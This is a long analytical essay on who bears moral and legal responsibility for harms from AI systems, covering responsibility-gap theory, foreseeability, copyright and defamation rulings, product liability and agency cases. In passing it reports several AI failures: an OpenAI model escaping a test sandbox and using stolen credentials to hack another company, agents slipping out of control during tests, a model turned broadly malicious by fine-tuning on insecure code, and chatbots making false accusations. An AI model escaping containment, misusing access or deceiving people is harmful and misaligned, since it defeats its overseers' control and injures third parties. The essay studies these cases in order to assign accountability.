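Matthias had already argued that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, errors remain possible, so the statistic does not help to decide who is responsible. He and Hilbert are partly answering different questions. Someone could use a failure rate to show that the manufacturer should have built a better lift, even though it would not settle who is responsible for one missed meeting. Matthias allowed in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He called this "a different point", and Hilbert's reply largely develops it.

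Developers seem to have considerable control over these rates. Hilbert cites a child-safety benchmark on which models scored from 0% to 90% for handling emotional grooming and manipulation. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 8%, GPT-5.2 scored 90%, and the later GPT-5.4 scored 77%. Hilbert calls such differences commercial choices. The scores show that much safer models were possible, but the drop from 90% to 77% may have been an accident.

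A developer has to estimate the odds of a model's outputs by testing, whereas a die's manufacturer can calculate the odds of a roll from the die's shape. Hilbert counts about 10^640,000 possible full-length prompts to GPT-4, so nobody can try them all. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one typical request in a million, a test of 100,000 such requests has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and it takes about three million to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A large company may be able to run that test, but someone fine-tuning a model at home probably can't, so the same harm can be foreseeable to one and not to the other.

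Hilbert's questions of attribution and causation have different answers for the two harms in the false photograph, the fake bribe and the copied composition. Attribution depends on what each party intended or should have known, and causation depends on whether its choices led to a foreseeable harm. The prompter intended to show a bribe and caused the model to draw one, but probably could not have foreseen that the picture would copy a photographer's composition. The base developer intended neither harm. It could foresee some copying, because image models sometimes reproduce their training pictures, but it could foresee the bribe only as one of many possible fakes. The fine-tuner made this politician easy to fake, and whether that was deliberate, careless or neither depends on the fine-tuner's motive. The deployer hosted a model of one politician's face without a filter, so it should have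 expected damaging fakes and could have blocked some. The photographer contributed causally but chose nothing about the system, and so is not to blame on the question of attribution.

### Intending a risk

Hilbert supports his account with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that people intend the means they use to reach their ends. This applies to a company that makes a companion chatbot emotionally intimate to keep people using it. The company intends users to become attached, even if it is horrified by what a lonely teenager then does.

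Most harmful outputs are not a means to anything the developer wants. If a medical chatbot stopped recommending wrong doses, its developer would have a better product. The developer runs a known risk, like a vaccine maker who knows that one dose in a million will cause a severe reaction, and neither intends the harm.

The intention Hilbert attributes to developers is therefore mostly what they knew or should have known. He accepts that nobody needs to have intended a specific output, as long as their deliberate decisions made that kind of output a foreseeable risk. The unbroken chain of intention does little to show who is at fault, since a chain of deliberate choices also leads from an iron mine to a stabbing and nobody blames the miners for it.

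One of his own examples shows why foreseeability matters more. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into another company's systems, taking about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Its task was to score well in a cybersecurity test, and its operators had disabled its safety classifiers to measure its full ability. Nobody intended the break-in or could have listed the steps in advance. But people who switch off the safeguards on a system built for hacking can foresee that it may hack the wrong target.

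### How general foreseeability can be

If foreseeing a harm in very general terms is enough, almost everyone can foresee almost everything. Camera makers know that some customers will take blackmail pictures, and AI developers know that some users will spread lies. Hilbert narrows this test by asking whether a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. Thompson's executive had to know that mistakes of the relevant kind were probable, not merely possible.

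Given both limits, an accuser has to identify a kind of harm, a reason to expect it and a reasonable precaution. Saying that people can misuse models is not enough. Kiener recalls that Amazon's assistant Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny. Alexa's makers may not have foreseen that dare, but afterwards they had good reason to look for similar ones and block them.

*Operational Agency* (2026) notes that manufacturers' internal risk assessments routinely serve as evidence of which hazards the manufacturers knew about, and proposes using an AI system's predictions of risk in the same way. If an agent's log records that a step may delete a customer's files, the operator had a warning. How much that warning counts depends on whether anyone could reasonably have found it among thousands of other log lines.

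Kiener accepts that many people are responsible for harm from AI, but he means that they must answer for it, not that they are all to blame. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with the driver. He owes them an explanation, even if only that he did his best. On Kiener's account, people must answer for a harm if they helped cause it, however slightly, and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind. He calls the result an abundance of responsibility. Most data creators had no such obligation, so they do not have to answer for the harm.

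In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) consider a researcher whose AI agent handles her email. The agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, or declines so many meetings that a student gets no supervision. If she were responsible only for messages she had foreseen or controlled, there would always be a gap in responsibility, because she delegated her email to avoid reading every message. Baum and colleagues instead ask whether she gave the agent adequate instructions and checked its work often enough for the risks. She can justify her instructions by showing that they were sound, or excuse a flaw in them by showing that she could not reasonably have known about it. Either response protects her from blame, but neither clears the agent's provider, which has its own duties.

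This is a better answer to Matthias than Hilbert's because it does not require anyone to have intended the harm, but it helps victims less in practice. A hundred engineers may each owe the student an explanation, but she would probably prefer one from somebody who can change the system. Kiener agrees that so much shared responsibility is hard to deal with.

### What a dataset maker can foresee

A dataset maker can most easily foresee harms that resemble the data. For example, a model may repeat home addresses that the dataset contains. But *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. When users asked about unrelated subjects, the model's answers included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. Someone who compiled such code before the experiment could have foreseen that the model would write insecure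 programs, but could hardly have foreseen its answers on unrelated subjects.

Now that researchers have published the result, anyone who releases a similar dataset has reason to attach a warning. It would be unfair to judge the maker of a dataset released years ago by today's knowledge, although the maker may still be able to add a warning or withdraw it. A fine-tuner who uses the dataset has less excuse, because they can test the finished model on unrelated subjects before publishing it.

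### The people behind a model's judgement

In a November 2026 paper, Singhal objects to safety policies and laws that treat a model as the sole source of its failures. According to Singhal, a model's conduct depends mainly on four groups: the people its training data came from, those who rated its answers, those who wrote the principles it is trained to follow, and those who decide how capable it may become before it needs more safeguards. The sociologist Bruno Latour gives the similar example of a speed bump, which keeps slowing cars after the engineer who ordered it has gone home. The conscience fallacy is the belief that a system is safe because developers have put a conscience into its most visible part, the model.

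Singhal's list includes people whom Hilbert groups under "developer", such as the raters. But Singhal admits that training sometimes produces behaviour that no contributor anticipated, whereas a speed bump does what its engineer expected. The point about unanticipated behaviour is close to Matthias's third premise. A rater whose ranking influenced a harmful answer may also have done nothing wrong.

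Singhal's standard of accountability is more useful, because it depends on people's knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. A manager who wrote the company's guidelines and saw the test results has all three, while a contractor who ranks answers according to those guidelines has little of any. The manager also has more reason to be careful than most supervisors, because a flawed guideline affects every copy of the model at once.

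Singhal worries that blame will fall on the machine instead of the people behind it, the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiment blamed the developer more than the system, but they had read what the developer did wrong. Singhal proposes that incident reports record who made the decisions as well as what the model did, which would give the public similar information.

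### When models write data and objectives

A developer can also let one model rate another's answers, so that no person chooses each reward. Matthias discussed an early version of this, in which programs evolve other programs. He argued that the programmer then loses even the little control they would keep over an ordinary neural network.

Hilbert replies that the chain of intention gets longer but does not break, because a person still gave the supervising model its task. It would break only if a system replaced its goals with new ones that did not come from any human input, and he says no existing system can do this. But an objective can originate with a developer who cannot foresee what it will become. Someone who wrote instructions for the first model in a series may have no idea what the tenth will reward. Matthias could accept that the chain is unbroken and still deny that the developer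 knew enough to be responsible.

A better reply is that the developer decides how much machine-written material to check. Suppose a model that rates answers scores flattering ones too highly. A developer who reads a few hundred of its ratings may notice this and correct it, while one who trains on millions of ratings without looking at any is careless. Some harms may remain that even a careful developer would have missed.

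### Compensation without blame

Defenders of the gap can accept that some people bear some responsibility. *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, describes a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility people strongly feel someone should bear and the amount the leading theories can assign. One of its examples is a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to warrant a fitting penalty. Naming a person at each of Hilbert's layers would not remove such a mismatch. Thompson also grants that a disaster can exceed the sum of the individual faults behind it.

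Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove a related result in a mathematical model of people and AI agents who influence one another. They set four conditions: only those who contributed to an outcome bear responsibility for it, nobody bears more than they could foresee, at least one party bears a substantial share, and the shares add up to the whole. Above a certain level of AI autonomy, no scheme that assigns responsibility to individual parties can meet all four. In a simplified case, if three parties could each foresee only a quarter of a harm, their shares would total at most three quarters, leaving a quarter of the responsibility unassigned.

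The theorem does not show which condition to give up. The last condition is the easiest to drop for blame, since nobody was to blame for the lorry driver's accident. It is harder to drop for compensation, because the victim's losses are the same whoever was at fault. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest holding groups collectively responsible above the threshold.

The defenders' best answer is therefore that some harms call for compensation without blame. Matthias gives the example of a remotely controlled vehicle that falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, when radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive from Earth. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. He mentions taxes and insurance as ways to spread such costs, and a compensation fund could likewise spread the cost of injuries caused by AI. *Responsibility Gaps* warns that payment may not close the moral gap, because making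 someone pay does not make them responsible.

But the gap probably does not always need filling. People who lose their homes in a storm may also want someone to blame, and nobody thinks morality has failed them if no one is. AI seems different because a human who gave the same fatal medical advice might be to blame, but a doctor who had taken every reasonable care would not be. *Responsibility Gaps* also reports the philosopher Peter Königs's opposing view that gaps are illusory because recklessness or malice by developers or users causes the harm. That is true of many cases but not all, as the crash involving Carol's software and Dan's tyres shows.

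Investigators should not begin an inquiry by assuming that nobody is to blame. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deciding not to assign individual blame. One of its chairs later explained the decision by saying that a list of "bad actors" would have torn the commission apart. A developer who says that nobody could have foreseen a harm should have to show what it tested and which warnings it received. Even a truthful developer can use this defence only once for each kind of harm. If the harm happens again, the people who knew about it and had the power to change the system are responsible for not doing so.

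## Liability for outputs that copy or defame

People can be liable for a harm they could not have foreseen, even though they are usually not to blame for it. George Harrison's 1970 song "My Sweet Lord" had the melody of the Chiffons' "He's So Fine", and an American court held him liable even though it found that he had copied it subconsciously. Defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation, usually requires more fault than copyright infringement does. One AI output can both infringe a copyright and defame someone, and the people liable for the copying may have had no part in the false statement.

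### Who makes the copy

In American law, anyone who makes or distributes an infringing copy is a direct infringer, even if they do not know that it infringes. But they must have chosen to make it. A shop that makes infringing photocopies for its customers is a direct infringer, but not if it only lets them operate the photocopiers themselves.

Secondary liability holds one party responsible for another's infringement. It is vicarious if the party could have controlled the infringement and had a direct financial interest in it, as when a market operator could expel sellers of bootleg records but profits from the crowds they attract. A party can also be liable for inducing or contributing to an infringement. All three forms of liability require a direct infringer.

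Lee and colleagues compare someone who runs their own model and writes the prompt to George Harrison, who was held liable for subconsciously copying a song. If that person asks for an "ice princess" and gets Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*, they are liable even if they never thought of the film. With a hosted service, the user writes the prompt and the deployer runs the model, so a court has to decide which of them made the copy.

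Their answer about who directly infringes depends on the user's request. Someone who types "elsa and anna from frozen" has chosen the infringement, and the deployer resembles a shop with self-service photocopiers. If the prompt is only "heroic princesses", the deployer's system picked Elsa out of countless possible princesses, so the deployer is the better candidate for direct infringer. Both may be direct infringers if a user requests a "frozen 3 screenplay" from a service whose developer fine-tuned it to write sequels. Some requests are hard to classify. A Midjourney user asked for a golden robot "which is not c3po" and got one resembling C-3PO from *Star Wars*. The user may have wanted a different robot, or may have known that naming the character would produce it.

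A court could in theory call both the user and the deployer indirect infringers, but then neither would be liable, because there would be no direct infringer. Lee and colleagues think this outcome is unlikely. They also admit that in cases between the clear ones, choosing the direct infringer is partly a policy decision. The choice is hard when a user asks for Elsa by name, because the user chooses whom to copy but supplies none of the drawing. A court that looks at who chose the work would name the user as the direct infringer, but one that looks at who supplied the copied expression would name the deployer, even for the most explicit request.

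### Liability further up the pipeline

Dataset makers, base developers and fine-tuners can directly infringe copyright before a model produces any output, because they copy works to collect or train on them. They can infringe even if they don't know that a particular work is protected. A defence such as fair use in the United States may excuse them, but that defence concerns their own copying, not what users later generate.

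For infringing outputs, Lee and colleagues consider how closely a supplier is involved with the infringer. They compare a developer that licenses its model to a business, and can stop doing so, to a dealer who sold blank cassettes cut to the exact length of Michael Jackson's albums, along with machines for copying them. A developer that releases its weights for anyone to download cannot cut off its users in this way. It looks more like the maker of a video recorder, whom the Supreme Court protected in 1984 because the machine had substantial lawful uses. But a model, unlike a video recorder, may contain enough of someone else's work to reproduce it.

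Data creators are almost never liable for outputs. Lee and colleagues can imagine an exception for someone who supplies training data, even their own, knowing that the model is meant for blatant infringement. When they wrote this, American courts could hold a party liable for knowingly contributing to an infringement, but the law has since changed.

### Cox v. Sony

Over two years, the internet provider Cox Communications received at least 163,148 notices that subscribers were infringing copyrights, and it cut off 32 subscribers for infringement. Sony and other music companies sued, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court rejected vicarious liability but upheld contributory liability, and the Supreme Court agreed to review only the contributory liability ruling, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory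 Copyright Infringement*.

On 25 March 2026 all nine justices ruled for Cox, though two of them did not join the majority's reasoning. *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (Crouch, 2026) explains that a provider is liable only if it intended the infringement, not merely because it knew of it and continued to serve the infringer. According to Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, intent can be established only by showing that the provider induced infringement or tailored its service to it.

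Much of Lee and colleagues' analysis of deployers no longer holds after *Cox*. They had argued that once Disney notified a service about infringing pictures of Elsa, the service would have to prevent similar ones or become liable. They worried that a model steered away from blond cartoon heroines in blue dresses might also be unable to draw Alice in Wonderland and Cinderella. Under *Cox*, such a notice is not enough for contributory liability. The supplier of a general-purpose model can point to its many lawful uses. Someone who sells an add-on that does little except draw Elsa, or advertises a model as a way to get free Disney pictures, is in a much weaker position.

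*Cox* protects a model supplier only from contributory liability. It does not protect a deployer that made the copy itself, and the older rule on vicarious liability still applies. The internet provider in that case carried songs that its subscribers had obtained elsewhere, while an image generator can produce Elsa for a user who has no picture of her. American copyright owners therefore have a stronger reason to argue that the deployer is the direct infringer.

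### Song lyrics in Munich

The Munich court took this view of the deployer when it refused to hold ChatGPT's users responsible for reproduced lyrics. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued over nine songs that were in OpenAI's training data. With web search switched off, its lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, and got versions close to the originals.

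In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), decided on 11 November, LG München I reasoned that OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the model and run it, while the questions contained none of the words the model returned. The court distinguished OpenAI's role from that of online radio recorders, where German courts treat the user as the maker of the copy, and sales platforms, which do not write their sellers' listings. It ordered OpenAI to stop the infringements, disclose its revenue from them and pay damages in an amount still to be set.

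The court left open an exception for outputs that the user provokes. Some of GEMA's tests used customised versions of ChatGPT with a standing instruction that the assistant knew every lyric and could reproduce it correctly and in full. That instruction prompted the model more strongly than an ordinary question would, but it still supplied no lyrics. The case would be harder if a user pasted in the first verse and demanded an exact continuation. The ruling is under appeal at Munich's higher regional court.

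The same court came close to that harder case on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's suit against the music generator Suno. GEMA's side had entered the complete original lyrics, the title and a musical style, and objected to the resulting melodies. It entered the prompt for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" 176 times, which produced about 350 recordings at two per prompt, and said it submitted the most striking ones. LG München I (2026) still held Suno liable for the outputs, which is consistent with the OpenAI ruling because the prompts specified nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. The number of attempts bears more on how often ordinary users would get such a copy than on who supplied the tune. This is also a first-instance ruling.

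The European Union's highest court may soon give more general guidance. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google because its Gemini chatbot allegedly reproduced news articles that it had retrieved from the web. The Hungarian court asked, among other things, whether the provider makes the reproduction when a user's own instruction matches or refers to the article. Szpunar (2026) advised the judges on 3 November in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*. According to Закон і Бізнес's *Чатботи зі штучним інтелектом можуть порушувати права видавців преси* (2026), he would hold the provider responsible if such use is part of its business model or if it did not take adequate measures to prevent that use. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. His test would give providers a direct reason to install filters, whereas a purely strict rule gives only an indirect one. But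 it concerns publishers' rights in retrieved articles, so it may not carry over to lyrics that a model has memorised.

### Two Ultraman cases in China

On 8 February 2024, in the first of two cases about the Japanese superhero Ultraman, the Guangzhou Internet Court held a deployer liable for infringing the rights to reproduce and adapt the character. Users who typed the character's name on the deployer's website got pictures of him. The deployer argued that a third party supplied the AI system and that it only provided access, according to LexBlog, but the court held it liable as the provider of the service.

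The court tailored the remedies to what the defendant controlled. It required measures that would stop ordinary prompts about Ultraman from producing similar pictures, but refused to order the deletion of Ultraman images from the training data because the defendant had not done any training. It awarded damages because the defendant had been careless. The defendant had no complaints system, did not warn users about the risk of infringement and did not clearly label the pictures, according to Mondaq's *An AI Company Generated Ultraman Pictures Were Found Liable of Copyright Infringement*. Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* reports that the copyright owner sought 300,000 yuan and got 10,000. *China issues world's 1st legally binding verdict on copyright infringement*, in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, describes the judgment as legally binding.

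In the second case, a platform in Hangzhou let users train add-ons on Ultraman pictures and share the add-ons, which anyone could use to generate variations. The Hangzhou Internet Court accepted that the platform had not itself created or distributed the infringing pictures. Hogan Lovells explain that the court nonetheless found the platform contributorily liable for not taking reasonable care, and rejected its claim to the "safe harbour" that protects some internet services. Song and Wang summarise the test as whether the platform knew or should have known of the infringement and failed to act effectively. An appeal court upheld the decision on 20 December 2024.

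The fine-tuners, who had picked the character, were not the defendants. A copyright owner will often prefer to sue the host, which is easier to find and can remove a thousand add-ons at once. In the United States, however, the Hangzhou reasoning would probably fail after *Cox*, because even knowledge was not enough there, and "should have known" is a lower standard. The owner would have to show that the platform encouraged infringement or existed mainly for it, and a site with thousands of add-ons for landscapes, fonts and invented faces could argue that it did neither.

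### Watermarks in London

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty withdrew its claims about training and copied outputs before judgment, so the High Court never decided who makes the copy when a user prompts a model and receives one. The remaining copyright claim was that Stability had brought an infringing article, the model, into Britain. Getty argued that the model was an infringing article because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright.

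The judge rejected this on 4 November 2025, holding that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, 2025). A week later, the Munich judges held that the lyrics were fixed in ChatGPT's parameters. The two rulings are easier to reconcile than they look, because the statutes differ and so did the claims. GEMA had shown that particular lyrics came out of the model almost intact, while Getty's argument did not depend on any photograph being retrievable.

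Getty won part of its trade mark claim. Some older versions of Stable Diffusion had generated pictures with distorted copies of the watermarks that Getty and its subsidiary iStock put on their previews. According to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*, the judge held Stability responsible for these watermarks, rather than the users who typed the prompts, because the company had ultimate control over the training data. The London and Munich courts disagree about whether a model can be a copy, but both hold the developer responsible for content that users did not request, for much the same reason.

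In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on copyright and refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks, as Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports.

### The dataset maker in Hamburg

The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying one of his pictures while building a dataset. The dataset lists web addresses and contains no pictures, but LAION had downloaded his from a stock agency's website to check with software that the picture matched its description. The Hamburg Regional Court treated the download as a reproduction, but dismissed his claim on 27 September 2024 because German law allows such copying for scientific research. LAION was not pursuing profit and gave the dataset away, and the judges did not think it mattered that companies could use it too.

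A higher court in Hamburg rejected Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 but allowed him to take the case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the Munich judges saw no conflict between the Hamburg case and their own ruling. They accepted that the law permits copying to assemble training data, but found that it does not permit the lasting reproduction of lyrics inside a model.

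Neither Hamburg court had to decide whether LAION was responsible for Stable Diffusion's outputs. A dataset maker's liability for outputs would have to be established separately, and *Cox* makes that harder in the United States because a collection of billions of ordinary pictures is hardly tailored to infringement.

### False statements about people

GEMA also complained that ChatGPT had attributed garbled versions of songs to their lyricists. The Munich judges rejected this part of its claim, partly because the versions were still recognisable as adaptations of the lyricists' work. Falsely accusing someone of a crime is more serious than crediting them with garbled lyrics.

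To win a defamation case in the United States, a person must generally show that the defendant published a false and damaging statement of fact about them to at least one other person, and was at fault. A private person usually has to prove negligence, while a public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted its truth.

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The summary included a made-up accusation that the Georgia radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Walters had no part in the lawsuit. Riehl had already received a reply that ChatGPT could not open the link he gave it, and he soon found that the accusation was false and did not print it. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia judge ruled against him without a trial in May 2025.

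She gave three independent reasons. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given OpenAI's warnings and the other signs of error. Walters had not proved fault under either the standard for private people or the one for public figures, which she thought applied to him. He had suffered no loss for which he could recover damages.

The second reason is likely to matter most in later cases. Walters argued in effect that OpenAI was negligent to release a system known to produce false statements. The judge wanted evidence of a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken and OpenAI had not, and Walters offered none. The first reason depends heavily on the fact that Riehl doubted the answer and checked it. A general warning would be a weaker defence against a plaintiff whose customers had believed a false answer.

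Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 because the AI summary above Google's search results had wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. It says customers cancelled contracts as a result. If it can prove this, it will have readers who acted on the false statement and losses that resulted, both of which Walters lacked. It would still have to show that Google was at fault.

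The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, saying that its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol and had continued to make false statements after he complained. They settled that August, and Meta took him on as an adviser on political bias, so no court ruled on the claim. In October he sued Google over answers that accused him of sexual crimes. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had misused developer tools to produce the statements and had not named anyone they misled. Google's argument resembles the Munich exception for provoked outputs, but in defamation it concerns publication, because people who prompt a false statement about themselves have not shown that anyone else read it. By the end of 2025 no court had decided the merits of either claim against Google.

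Starbuck's complaint to Meta shows why a notice matters more in defamation than it now does in American contributory copyright liability. Without a notice, it is hard to prove that anyone at the company knew an answer was false. Once the victim reports the false answer and the company does nothing, ignorance becomes a much weaker excuse. A disclaimer may help the company in a defamation case by persuading a court that readers should not have believed the statement, but it does not make a copied lyric original.

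American law also protects websites from liability for what their users post. OpenAI did not rely on that protection against Walters, and it would have been hard to apply, because Riehl, the user, did not write the accusation. German courts can order a company to stop repeating a falsehood without finding the company at fault. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a provisional order of this kind against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had wrongly said that the campaign group Campact was funded by taxpayers.

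### Different parties for the same picture

For the false photograph, defamation law places almost all the liability on the prompter, who knowingly published a lie. The deployer showed it only to the prompter, who was not deceived, and the other parties published nothing about the politician. The photographer's copyright claim reaches more parties. The dataset maker copied the original, and the base developer probably did too, though an exception may protect either. Under the Munich reasoning, the deployer made the infringing output, because a request for a bribe scene did not specify the photographer's composition. The prompter is also liable for publishing the copy, even without having seen the original. The photographer has a weak claim against the fine-tuner, who contributed a face and not the composition. For a defamation claim against the fine-tuner, the politician would have to show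 that the fine-tuner helped with this lie or one like it.

The prompter can therefore be liable for an infringing copy without being the author of anything. A user who pastes in half a lyric and obtains the rest might also be responsible for the copy, under the Munich exception. That user's greater control over the output would increase their liability without making them an author, because copying a lyric faithfully involves no creative choice. Authorship does not protect a prompter from liability either. Li, whom the Beijing court recognised as the author of his Stable Diffusion picture, would still have infringed if he had put Ultraman in it and posted it online.

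A short, open prompt gives the user little control over the output, so the US Copyright Office would not consider the user its author, and the Munich judges would not consider the user the maker of the copy. That protection covers only the generation of the output. A user who asks for a song's words and prints them on T-shirts to sell, rather than just reading them at home, could be liable for those new copies even if someone else was responsible for the first.

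## Liability for injury

Suppose a patient takes ten times the safe dose of a medicine because a pharmacy's chatbot recommended it. Her claim falls under tort law, the general law of injuries. If the pharmacy bought the chatbot from a vendor, and the vendor built it on a base developer's model, she might sue the pharmacy for carelessness, the vendor for selling a defective product, and the base developer for supplying a defective part of it. She might also argue that one company was acting on another's behalf.

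### Carelessness

Negligence is the legal term for carelessness that makes someone liable. The injured person must show that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused a harm of a kind it should have foreseen. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as an inequality. On his account, it is careless to leave out a precaution if

$$B < P \times L$$

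where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *L* is the size of the loss, and *P* is how much the precaution lowers the chance of that loss. Suppose a check on recommended doses costs the pharmacy $50,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a fatal mistake from 2% to 0.5%. If a death counts as a loss of $5 million, the check prevents an expected loss of $75,000 a year, so leaving it out is careless. Courts rarely have such figures. But the inequality helps to explain why the judge in Mark Walters's case against OpenAI wanted evidence of a particular precaution.

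*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) points out that a harm needs to be foreseeable only in kind, not in the exact way it came about. A company therefore cannot excuse itself by calling an AI agent unpredictable, because the agent's unpredictability is part of the risk. This argument is convincing when a company lets an agent delete files and loses some of them, but less so when the kind of harm is a surprise, as it was for the first researchers who fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and got malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

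### Defective products

Product liability removes the need to prove carelessness, at least in principle. The patient would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. A model that recommends dangerous doses is more likely to have a design defect than a manufacturing defect, such as a crack in a single bottle, because every copy of the model has the same weights. For a design defect, many American states require proof that a reasonable alternative design was available, so the parties would still have much of the same argument about precautions.

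American courts have also hesitated to call information a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court ruled for the publisher, because the ideas in a book are not a product and the publisher had no duty to check them. But the judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that faulty software might also be a product. It is therefore unclear whether a court would treat a chatbot's advice on mushrooms like the book or like faulty software.

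Claimants can avoid this difficulty by suing over a system's design rather than its content. Someone who sues over a platform's autoplay feature, for example, does not have to show that any particular video was harmful. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a woman who had used their social media platforms as a child. She blamed features such as autoplay and algorithmic recommendations (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, 2026). The companies planned to appeal.

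### Google and Character.AI

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied product liability to a chatbot and to the supplier of its technology. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024, after months of intense conversations with characters based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google.

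Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and had only invested in the company and provided services to it. Garcia described a closer relationship. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a language model called LaMDA as engineers at Google. Google refused to release it, citing its safety policies, but encouraged them to keep working on the technology. They left in 2021 to start Character Technologies. Google later supplied the company with computing, and in August 2024 it licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both men.

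American law usually protects the supplier of a sound component that someone else builds into a dangerous product. The supplier is liable if the component was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the product and the integration made the product defective. On 21 May 2025 the judge let Garcia's claim against Google proceed on the integration ground. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, Garcia had alleged that the app was built on Google's architecture and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to its design. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

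The judge dismissed only a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Google still denied making any component of the app. The judge had to assume at this stage that Garcia's allegations were true, so her ruling shows that a model's supplier can be liable as a component maker, but not that Google was. Press reports in January 2026 said that the parties had agreed to settle, and no jury decided the question.

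Google was also an unusual supplier. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, describes how Character AI began inside Google, left and then partly returned. A base developer that sells access to thousands of strangers on standard terms has no such part in designing their apps. It could still be liable if the model were defective, for instance if it encouraged self-harm in ordinary use, regardless of the app.

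Character.AI is now bankrupt, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). If a deployer has no money left, a claim against the supplier may be the only one worth bringing.

### Workday and its customers

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, the principal, with the principal's authority. An AI agent is neither a person nor a company, so it is not an agent in this sense. Plaintiffs usually use agency law to make the principal pay for what the agent did, but in *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant used it to sue Workday as the agent.

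Derek Mobley said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and had been rejected every time. He alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. American discrimination statutes cover employers and their agents, and Workday argued that it was neither. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent to proceed, as Blycha and colleagues note. She reasoned that the employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday, because its software allegedly rejected some applicants and recommended others. She dismissed a separate claim that Workday was an employment agency.

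In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim as a group. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

On this reasoning, a vendor is more exposed to liability the more of the decision its customers delegate to it. A vendor that only sells a spreadsheet has not taken over any hiring. A base developer whose model the vendor licensed would be harder to hold liable, since it has no dealings with the employers. The ruling also depends on statutes that mention agents, so the patient who received the wrong dose could not automatically rely on it.

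### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can sue even if no injured person does. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* over an OpenAI system's July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that about 700 AI agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, whereas Hilbert gives four and a half. The state also says OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

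The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It alleges unfair competition (unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices) and public nuisance (interference with rights that a community shares). The state wants court orders, penalties, restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. It did not sue to compensate Hugging Face for an injury, so a win would not establish that OpenAI was negligent towards Hugging Face.

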